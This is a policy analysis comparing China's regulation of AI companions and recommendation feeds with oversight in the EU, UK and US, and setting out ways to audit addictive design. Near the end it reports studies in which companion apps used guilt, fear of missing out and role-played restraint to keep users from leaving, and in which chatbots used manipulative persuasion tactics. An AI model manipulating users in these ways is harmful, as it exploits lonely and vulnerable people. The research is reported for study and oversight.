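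The fines remain small relative to revenue. MiniMax's companion app Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, earned US$18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). That is about $69,000 a day, so the maximum fine of about $30,000 is less than half a day's revenue. An order to stop the service is a much greater threat, but it would also cut off the users whose dependence was the reason for acting.

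Ethics review could provide an outside check on AI companions. In April 2026, ten agencies issued rules that require expert review of some AI research and development, including certain systems that strongly affect people's emotions. Duan and colleagues think companions may well fall into this group. But companies can skip the expert review if another procedure already makes ethics a condition of approval.

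### Do the safety tests cover manipulation?

A companion built on a large generative model also goes through the heavier of the two filing tracks, in which officials test the model. Companies prepare using the technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The requirements list 31 risks in five groups, and the national standard that followed in 2025 keeps the list.

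| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright or trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers |

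None of the 31 risks listed in the 2024 requirements is manipulation, flattery or dependence. The closest is harm to people's physical or mental health. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. If a company wrote only 20 questions on health, they would make up at most 1% of the bank, and its model could fail all of them and still reach 90%.

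The test assesses each answer separately, so adding more health questions would not solve the problem. The companion in the midnight example would pass because each of its messages is harmless. To catch it, a tester would have to play a lonely user over many sessions and check whether the replies discouraged the user from seeing other people.

The standards may improve. Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards for companions were still to come. In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), the legal scholar Cui Jingzi proposes a negative list of prohibited conduct, so that officials can check compliance with the ban on manipulation. It would start with two designs specific enough for a tester to recognise: making users feel guilty for leaving, and promising them exclusivity to get them to pay.

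### What has happened since July

The biggest change was the removal of custom characters from three chatbots by the end of the Measures' first day. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed theirs on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security, though only some of them used the characters.

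The law did not require platforms to close the feature. In Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, explained why they did. A character built as a work tool could become a companion by remembering the user, and platforms had too many characters to check one by one, so closing the feature was the safe choice. In the same article, the commentator Tian Feng pointed out that Shanghai's regulator had already had 14,000 offending characters taken down, which suggests that platforms' own checks had missed a lot.

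The closures pushed many users from general chatbots to apps whose whole business is companionship. Doubao gave people three months to transfer their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, before deleting it on 15 October, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Beijing Daily found users discussing how to rebuild a character's personality elsewhere, and rival apps advertising to attract them.

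Those apps have visibly changed. On 16 July, Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) reported two-hour reminders on Maoxiang and Zhumengdao. Zhumengdao's mode for minors limits use to 40 minutes a day and spending to 200 yuan a month. The app EVE accepts only adults and checks their identity. But new users of Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao could start chatting without an identity check. On Maoxiang, a user who mentioned growing taller got a warning about minors but could close it and keep chatting. The reporter got the same warning after claiming to be 13.

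A month later, Beike Finance's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a pupil in her last year of middle school who had four accounts on a companion app, three of them registered to adults. The adult accounts offered mostly romantic plots, while the minor's account offered friendship. As in gaming, the limits apply to the account, whoever is using it.

Paid features have changed less. After about ten exchanges with a new character on Xingye, a Beijing Daily reporter got a message saying that the character's files contained new secrets, perhaps about the user. Reading them cost 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan. Xingye also charged for a record of a love confession and for the character's private memos. Article 8 leaves open whether this is emotional manipulation or ordinary storytelling. A user complaint might have tested the question, but the number Xingye published for reporting harmful content was out of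 service.

Officials have kept their attention on indecent content. The CAC's July campaign to protect minors also targeted AI characters that produced suggestive or vulgar material, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). EchoMe, an app the newspaper had exposed in the spring, left the app stores after the local regulator stepped in and had not returned by 21 July. That case concerned sexual content and a mode for minors that users could skip with one tap.

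A few news searches found no fines under the Measures and no count of the assessments companies have filed. The searches could easily have missed a local notice, and the first annual reviews may not be due yet. For now, the public can see that companies have added reminders and closed features, but not whether any provincial office has read a report and objected to its findings about dependence.

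### Who is a provider, and who is dependent?

Chinese scholars mostly support the Measures but criticise their definitions. Dong and Wang find "emotional interaction" too abstract and suggest four signs: exchanges continue over time, replies draw on what the software knows about the user, replies go beyond any task to offer comfort, and the service exists mainly to build a relationship. A service need not show all four. These signs would help with clear cases, but an office assistant that people confide in would still be hard to classify, because it is meant for work but may provide companionship.

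Dong and Wang also ask who counts as the provider. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual offering a companion service, but the final text does not define the term. Many companion apps run on a model that another company built. Article 11 regulates model training, which suggests that it covers the model's maker, but the duties on reminders and exit only make sense for the company that runs the app. Dong and Wang would put the main duties on the app's operator. The model's maker would share responsibility if it knew, or should have known, about a harmful use and kept supplying the model without reasonable limits.

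A third criticism is that the Measures identify vulnerable users by age alone. An adult with a serious mental illness gets the same general protection as anyone else until a crisis begins. Dong and Wang propose a risk questionnaire before people use the most immersive features, with stricter limits for those at high risk and a ban on companies using the answers commercially. Companion apps would still hold a record of their users' mental health, and people who feared losing their companion would have good reason to lie on the questionnaire.

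Zhang Linghan thinks the hardest problem is that nobody has set numerical thresholds for when a platform has induced addiction, or when a user's distress requires a human to step in. If the threshold is too low, companies will call a user's family over a bad day, and if it is too high, they will miss people in danger. Cui wants human reviewers to correct such mistakes. She also wants companies to judge risk partly by the app's effect on the rest of a user's life, which is more relevant than hours of use but much harder to observe without more surveillance.

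### Companions as a comfort

Dependence is hard to define partly because companions help people. Xin describes companions as a refuge for young people under pressure whose relationships have disappointed them. Just Security cites research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half of them live without their children. Short-term relief doesn't show whether years of use help, but it is a reason not to treat every attachment as harmful.

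The government also takes this view. A State Council plan of August 2025 calls for faster development of companion applications, and Article 6 of the Measures encourages companionship for older people. That may be why the ban on simulating an older user's relatives was dropped. A widow can now talk to a character with her husband's voice, which could comfort her, keep her from grieving, or both.

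For adults, the Measures rely mainly on reminders, user controls and easy ways to leave. Chen Zihan approves of this restraint, and Cui argues that companies should not restrict users just because they have formed a bond. The Doubao and Qwen closures were far blunter than either scholar recommends. Just Security reports that some people lost characters modelled on dead relatives or partners, while some parents were relieved that their small children could no longer use them.

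The closures could also show how AI companions affect their users, which the reminders and questionnaires can't. Millions of people may have lost a companion on the same day, for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. ByteDance can presumably see how many of them moved to Maoxiang and how long they now spend there, but nobody has published those figures. Nor has anyone asked the people who stopped whether they are lonelier or see more of their friends.

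## How do registers and audits in other countries compare?

ByteDance has not published what happened to the Chinese users who lost their AI companions, and no Chinese rule requires it to. In the EU, ByteDance has had to give internal data about its video app TikTok to officials, who have published their conclusions. The table compares the main foreign schemes with China's registry.

| Scheme | Who must disclose | To whom | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
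|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm registry | Firms whose algorithms could sway public opinion | The CAC, plus a short public entry | The CAC, mostly on paper | Warning, suspension, fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The European Commission and the public | Auditors whom the platform pays, the Commission, approved researchers | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
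| EU AI Act register | Providers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | A largely public EU database | Mostly the provider, then national authorities | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| UK register | Central government bodies | The public | Nobody outside the body | Nothing formal |
| New York City hiring law | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Job applicants and the public | An independent auditor, then a city agency | Fine of up to $1,500 per violation |

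### The EU's duties for large platforms

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms. Each year they must assess how their services, including their recommendation algorithms, could harm the public, for example by damaging people's mental health. They must then take effective steps to reduce those risks. An independent auditor checks each platform's compliance once a year, though the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The platform publishes both the assessment and the audit, with confidential passages removed. Researchers can apply for access to internal data, and users must be able to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling.

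The duty depends on how many people use a service, so a shopping or drama app can be covered even if it has no forum. Hongguo's audience in China would easily exceed a threshold of about a tenth of the population. Outsiders can also criticise the published assessment, whereas China's is confidential.

The profiling-free feed has much the same weakness as China's opt-out, but Europeans can go to court over how a platform offers it. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. Meta appealed.

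### The TikTok case

The Commission has issued two sets of preliminary findings against TikTok that directly concern persuasion. TikTok can contest both before any final decision.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), the European Commission objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. It says TikTok assessed its risks without regard to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend in the app at night and how often people open it. The known fields of a Chinese filing do not include those figures either.

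The Commission also thought TikTok's remedies were weak because people can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendation algorithm. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

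The charges of 6 November concern what the feed shows. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects to repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A video about a day's meals may be harmless on its own but harmful when a user sees hundreds in a row.

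Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, read TikTok's published assessment for 2025 and found several gaps in it:

- TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which covers extended use, repetitive content and social comparison. It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, so a reader can't tell how it rated rabbit holes.
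- TikTok's main safeguard, "dispersion", is meant to stop the feed from showing similar videos in a row. The company doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows.
- To support the medium rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that stay up, so the removals are no evidence that it works.
- TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them and not by what happened to their feeds.

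Much the same problem arises when a Chinese company counts reminders. A firm that writes its own report tends to pick a number it already has, which usually comes from content moderation.

The Commission obtained internal documents and data instead of relying on the report, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. An official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The CAC's lack of access to code therefore looks like a weaker excuse, because it could test a feed from the outside in the same way.

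The tests found flaws in TikTok's tools that no filing would have contained. The Commission says refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. China's 2024 checklist requires such a button, but a company could comply on paper with one whose effect wears off. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for than on signals such as viewing time. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm, according to ChinaTechNews.

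The Commission keeps its exact methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so independent researchers can't repeat the tests, although TikTok can inspect the evidence. TikTok says the November findings distort how its platform works. The case shows little about the DSA's other checks. The Commission's summary of its February evidence lists risk assessments, internal data, research and expert interviews, but not the yearly audits. The Commission has separately accused TikTok of making it hard for researchers to request public data.

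### Large fines, slow cases

ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. On that figure, the maximum DSA fine would be about $11 billion.

Whether it deters companies depends on the fine they expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the EU brings in a tenth of ByteDance's revenue and autoplay adds 1% to its EU revenue.

| Fine | Amount | Years of autoplay revenue from the EU ($186 million a year) |
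|---|---|---|
| DSA maximum | $11.2 billion | 60 |
| Same size as the fine on X in December 2025 | About $140 million | 0.75 |
| Maximum under China's 2022 Provisions | About $15,000 | Less than an hour |

The European Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Even if TikTok expected a fine of that size, keeping autoplay would be profitable. The Commission can also impose daily penalties until a company complies. These may be a stronger deterrent, because autoplay also earns money every day.

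The DSA is slow in a contested case. The Commission opened its main investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach the findings on addictive design. By early December 2026 it had still not made a final decision on them, and the feed had kept running in the meantime.

The EU can move quickly when the feature is narrow and the threat is clear. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching and liking videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok halted it two days later, and that August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. Rewarding people for watching is the clearest example of addictive design in either market, and Chinese viewers of Hongguo were still earning coins for it in the autumn of 2026,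 more than two years after the EU acted.

Two proposals would make such cases easier. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

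The Digital Fairness Act would apply to every trader with an online interface, not just large platforms. It would ban designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers and let the Commission extend a list of forbidden patterns, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of turnover for some widespread infringements. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), the draft Act also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", which consumer law protects, and this smaller change may matter as much. An app that manipulates someone into another hour of viewing could then break consumer law even if that person spends nothing.

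Isola expects the Act to require controls that let users disable features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Judging by China's opt-out, the effect of these controls will depend largely on whether the features are on by default. Neither proposal is law, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change both.

### The AI Act covers less than its ban suggests

The EU's AI Act has explicitly banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies only if the AI also has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

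Feeds and companions can fall under this ban, but proving a breach would be hard. The provider of the companion that gradually turned the woman with the soap operas against her sister may have trained it only to keep conversations going, and may never have wanted that result. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines suggest that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. The guidelines treat a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative as a clear example of deception, but a companion that admits to being software does not fit that example. Loneliness is not among the listed vulnerabilities either. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, so a court could read the ban more broadly.

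The Act's register will not fill the gap, because it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit decisions. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommendation algorithms of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final text left them out. Ordinary companion apps are not on the list either, though one that reads emotions from a user's voice or face might qualify. Since August 2026, the Act has required providers of new chatbots to make clear that people are talking to AI, as China's 2026 Companion Measures also do.

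An EU amendment published in July 2026 delayed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, now apply from August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. China, by contrast, started collecting filings before it had criteria for judging them.

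The EU register has one rule worth copying. A provider may decide that its system, although used in a high-risk field, does only a minor task and so escapes the strict rules, but it must still register the system. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, and the Parliament and member states refused. Officials therefore have a record of each company's decision to exempt itself and can question it.

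### Records that nobody checks

In Britain, the weak point is registration itself. The register covers tools that public bodies use to make or influence decisions about people, or that deal directly with the public, but not feeds run by private companies. Central government departments have had to file since February 2024. Pi and colleagues found that the number of records grew from fewer than ten in 2022 to about 80 in 2025.

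Each record gives much more detail than a Chinese entry, including how the tool works, what data it uses and what effect it may have. Anyone can search the site and send comments. But public bodies write their own records, nobody outside checks them, and public bodies face no formal penalty for leaving a tool out.

Register entries can become outdated, as the one for DARAT did. Two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, developed this tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. In their 2022 entry, they listed 46 risk factors and the data behind the tool, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the entry. Pi and colleagues learned from other sources that the police had put the tool on hold, but someone reading only the register would have thought deployment was still planned.

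But the British register lets outsiders notice this kind of failure. Pi and colleagues could compare what was promised with what was published, and campaigners at Amnesty International UK have used the register's records to criticise police algorithms. If a Chinese company breaks a promise in its self-assessment report, only the CAC can tell.

New York City requires narrower audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool is being used.

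For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the bias audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. The students found 18 audit reports, covering fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit means that the employer broke the law, uses a tool the law doesn't cover or uses no tool at all.

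The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers often treat as a warning sign. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse result has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, and so not to publish the audit.

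In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law required audits but did not give the agency a list of who had to comply. China did better here, since app stores that ask for a filing number give companies a reason to register.

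### American states and Australia

No American state runs a register of feeds like China's, but several regulate AI companions and feeds aimed at minors. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a two-day breach could cost as much as the maximum fine under the Chinese Measures.

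California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have crisis procedures for all users and to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators dropped a clause from an earlier draft that would have restricted unpredictable rewards, the feature closest to addictive design.

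The state laws on feeds solve a persistent problem with Article 8 of China's Provisions. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) defines an "addictive feed" by how it works, broadly as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device, so officials don't have to prove that anyone became addicted. Platforms may not provide such a feed to under-18s without a parent's consent. This makes a non-personalized feed the default for minors, as the Chinese commentator quoted earlier wanted for everyone. The act takes effect 180 days after the attorney general completes its rules. California passed a similar law the same year, which requires platforms to work out who is a minor from 2027.

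The definition's drawbacks are that it treats helpful and harmful personalised feeds alike, does not cover autoplay, and requires age checks, as the Chinese gaming limits do. States have also used the courts. TikTok agreed in 2026 to pay Alabama $100 million over teenage addiction, according to a headline carried in *EU tells TikTok to fix ‘harmful’ For You feed, threatens fines* (2026). EU officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation algorithm as their own case.

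Australia went further on age, banning under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025, and its High Court has heard a challenge to the ban. An "opt out" law aimed at large technology companies' algorithms was still only a government proposal in November 2026. China's experience suggests asking three questions of any such law, none of which China's own rules settle well: is the switch easy to find, does the choice last, and must platforms publish how many people use it?

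### Does China's experience transfer?

Some readers will object that none of this is relevant to a democracy. China's regulator can summon a company's managers, who usually do what it wants. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba closed their custom chatbot characters even though no law required it. The regulator answers to a party that also wants to steer public opinion, and no independent court or newspaper is likely to stop it. A policy might therefore succeed there only because companies are afraid, or fail only because officials were busy with something else.

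The objection holds for China's successes. The gaming limits rely on a national identity database, and the fast closure of chatbot characters relied on fear of what officials might do. A country without that database and that fear should not expect the same results from copying the rules, and many countries would not want either.

The failures are a different matter. If a rule fails where the state can lean so hard on companies, a weaker regulator with the same rule will probably do no better. A ban on addiction without a definition, a fine worth seconds of revenue and a form that omits viewing time would be weak anywhere. The foreign record supports this:

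| Weakness in China | Where it recurs |
|---|---|
| The firm assesses its own risks | TikTok's DSA assessment, British government records |
| Firms can report activity instead of effects | TikTok cites removals and the adoption of its tools |
| The scope of the duty is unclear | New York City's hiring law |
| A harm that is hard to prove | The AI Act's ban on manipulation |
| Small or absent penalties | New York City, Britain |

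Two of these rows are about government tools and recruitment software, not persuasive AI. They are still useful because they concern how organisations behave when they must describe their own software.

The CAC may have neglected addictive design because it cared more about gossip and loyalty, and a regulator whose only job was to protect users might get more out of the same registry. The evidence can't rule this out. The CAC has the legal power to demand data and has shown that it can test chatbots, so its poor record on feeds partly reflects its priorities. The TikTok case also suggests that priorities matter, since a regulator that looked for compulsive use found evidence of it without the source code. But a regulator that cared more about users would still receive filings that contain nothing about the harm.

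Evidence about how people behave is more likely to apply in other countries than evidence about institutions. The Chinese viewers who stayed up after a celebrity told them to go to bed were responding to a feed, not to the government. The European Commission also concluded that screen-time tools do little on TikTok, Douyin's sister app. Habits and apps differ between countries, so the size of an effect may differ too, but a regulator would be unwise to assume that reminders work better in Europe than in China until someone has tested them there.

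The main advantage of the democracies is that outsiders can check how well oversight is working. Students exposed the gaps in New York's audits, a legal scholar critiqued TikTok's risk assessment, and a campaign group took Meta to court. Filings in these places are often as thin as China's, but outsiders can find that out. This only works if governments publish the filings, so a country that copied China's confidential self-assessments would lose that advantage.

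### Free speech

The most serious objection to regulating feeds in a democracy is that ranking is a form of speech. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and a government that could overrule her would control the press. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that platforms also engage in protected expression when they compile and order other people's posts under their own standards.

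The court left open how this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. There is a fairly strong case for treating such a feed differently, because a company whose founder denied needing an editor-in-chief, as ByteDance's did, can't easily claim an editor's rights over the result. But real feeds also promote or demote material by the platform's own standards. A federal appeals court declined in September 2025 to block California's rules on addictive feeds, though partly on procedural grounds, and individual companies can still challenge them.

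Disclosure can run into the same objection. In 2024 the same appeals court found that California had probably violated the Constitution by making platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. Reporting those definitions forces a company to take a public position on contested subjects and invites officials to pressure it. In December 2024 a federal judge also blocked a California requirement that platforms publish how many minors use them and how many have parental consent for addictive feeds, even though asking for usage figures seems much less intrusive. A Chinese-style registry with public statements about safeguards would therefore be hard to defend in American courts, though European platforms already publish far more.

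A second worry is that officials will use their oversight powers for purposes other than protecting users. China's 2022 Provisions ban addictive algorithms but also order companies to promote approved content. When officials demand a change to a feed, the company may not be able to tell whether they want to protect users' sleep or have another reason. Some of this criticism also applies to the European Commission, which is the EU's political executive and also enforces the DSA. But the Commission has to give reasons for its decisions, which companies can challenge in the EU's courts.

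The EU's TikTok case is not about removing content, as officials say, but the November findings single out sadness, isolation and body image, so someone had to decide which lawful subjects become harmful when repeated. A later Commission could make the same argument about political anger or criticism of the Commission. The February findings carry less of this risk because they concern autoplay, infinite scroll and night-time notifications, which work the same way whatever the video is about. Officials can restrict these features without judging the videos' subjects.

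## What would a filing or audit have to measure?

Before officials restrict a feature such as autoplay, they need evidence that it keeps people watching longer than they want to. A description of the software can't provide that evidence. Researchers have several ways to get it, but none is enough by itself.

### Planned and actual viewing

The most direct sign of addictive design is a gap between how long people meant to watch and how long they did. Companies log actual viewing time, but they don't normally record how long people planned to watch.

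In *Just One More Clip*, the Princeton economist Bao (2025) inferred viewers' plans from what they paid on an American short-drama app. The drama had 80 one-minute episodes. After some free ones, viewers unlocked the rest with nonrefundable tokens. A later presentation with the same title (Bao, 2026) gives the price list.

| Package | Episodes it unlocks, on average | Price per episode | Share of purchases |
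|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 | 8 | $0.62 | 34% |
| $9.99 | 17 | $0.57 | 36% |
| $19.99 | 38 | $0.53 | 20% |
| $29.99 | 82 | $0.37 | 11% |

A viewer who buys the smallest package six times spends about $30 on 48 episodes, when one $29.99 package would have unlocked the whole drama. Someone who planned to watch that much would have bought the large package, so Bao infers that a viewer who buys a small one plans to watch only a few more episodes. By this reasoning, people who bought tokens planned to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51. The excess is 82.1% in the latest abstract, which appears in *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

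An innocent explanation is that cautious viewers buy a small package to find out whether the drama is any good. Bao tested this by calculating how much money viewers would have saved or lost if everyone had bought the $9.99 package instead of their first $4.99 one at a given stage. The swap would have cost more for people who were sampling and then quit. On average, it would have saved money only between episodes 40 and 70, by $0.20 to $2.62 per person, based on only 254 observations. The 82.1% therefore probably includes some sampling. It also covers only one drama, and only the 23% or so of its 11,512 viewers who paid.

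A free app such as Hongguo has no token sales to analyse, but it could let users state their plans. In the American experiment on self-set limits, 89% of people offered the optional tool used it, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*. The Hamilton Project reports that the same research attributed an estimated 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. Bao's equivalent figure would be 45%, since 23 of the 51 minutes were unplanned. The two percentages come from different apps and methods, so their rough agreement is only mildly encouraging.

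Hongguo has promised to let users choose their own reminder times. If it does, those times will indicate when users plan to stop, and the company could report how often people watch past them and by how much. People who set reminders probably worry about their viewing more than others do, so a regulator would also want the app to ask a random sample of users how long they plan to watch. Even then, some people would watch longer than planned because the videos were better than they expected.

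### Taking a feature away

The gap doesn't show which feature caused it. To find out, a company can withhold one feature, such as autoplay in a video app, from a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Large companies already run tests like this. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses a 60-day test on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation software as it stood at the start, while the other got every update.

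Random assignment matters because a feature's intended effect is a poor guide to its actual effect. In the experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed, reminders to go to sleep raised late-night use by 14.75%, which a description of the reminders would not have revealed.

Outsiders can run some of these tests without the company's help:

- Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that changed the advertising they saw. Hiding 82% of the ads raised time on the site by only 6%.
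- A regulator ran the trial in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025). A six-second pause before an app opened cut young people's daily social media activity by more than a third. Across the interventions it tried, people gave up on 13% to 28% of their attempts to open an app.
- For *WatchLens* (2026), researchers built their own video platform and changed only the rule that picks what to offer after each video. People watched for longer when the rule picked similar videos.

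The Danish trial is the most useful model for the CAC, but outside tests have limits. Phone apps are harder to alter than websites, and a research platform doesn't have Douyin's supply of videos.

Time spent on a feed is also a poor guide to its other effects. The Star's *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) describes a Meta-backed experiment in which people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without algorithmic feeds, but their political attitudes did not change. A filing that reported only time spent would not show whether a feed was changing users' opinions.

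### Test accounts

Researchers can also create accounts, give them a fixed pattern of behaviour and record what the feed serves. A team at Northeastern University ran TikTok's phone app on simulated devices for *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They copied one account's viewing history onto others, so that any later difference between the feeds came from what each account did next.

In one run, an account that kept watching cooking videos got a feed that was 30.5% cooking. An identical account that skipped them got 16%, and one that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75%, so the button worked. The team then had some accounts watch their old topic again. Among those that had only skipped videos, the topic came back strongly in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five sports-betting runs. It also came back after "Not Interested", but less often. A company could truthfully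 report that its button removes 84% of unwanted videos and leave out how easily they return.

Test accounts show what a feed supplies, but not how it affects a person, for example through lost sleep or regret. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) adds that audits using these accounts can be hard to reproduce and that their results may soon go out of date. It also suggests using them to check the audit reports that companies have to produce, which may be their best use.

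They are particularly good for checking protections for children, because no real child has to see harmful content. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than older accounts did.

### Trying to leave

To test an opt-out, a tester can ask recruits to switch personalisation off, time them, and count how many succeed. The tester can then use the company's logs to count how many people still have it off a month later. The audit would also need to measure the share of users who ever try to opt out, because a 95% success rate means little if only one user in a thousand looks for the switch.

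An auditor can test a companion app by saying goodbye and checking whether the reply is manipulative, which takes only an account and a script. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation in reply to a farewell. The tactics included guilt, fear of missing out and role-played physical restraint, and they made people stay longer. The test would miss a companion that never pleads but is so comforting that the user seldom wants to leave.

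### How far chatbots move opinions

To measure persuasion, researchers ask people for their view, have them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. They compare the change with that in a group who had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 percentage points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, whereas telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence added much more. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

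How far a chatbot shifts people's opinions doesn't show whether it manipulated them, since it could shift opinion by ten points with either sound or invented evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured tactics separately from results. The Google DeepMind study tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy topics, 30.3% of the model's replies contained tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. How often the model used these tactics did not reliably predict how many people it swayed, so a filing would need both numbers. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, which suggests that a Chinese filing couldn't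 rely on American results.

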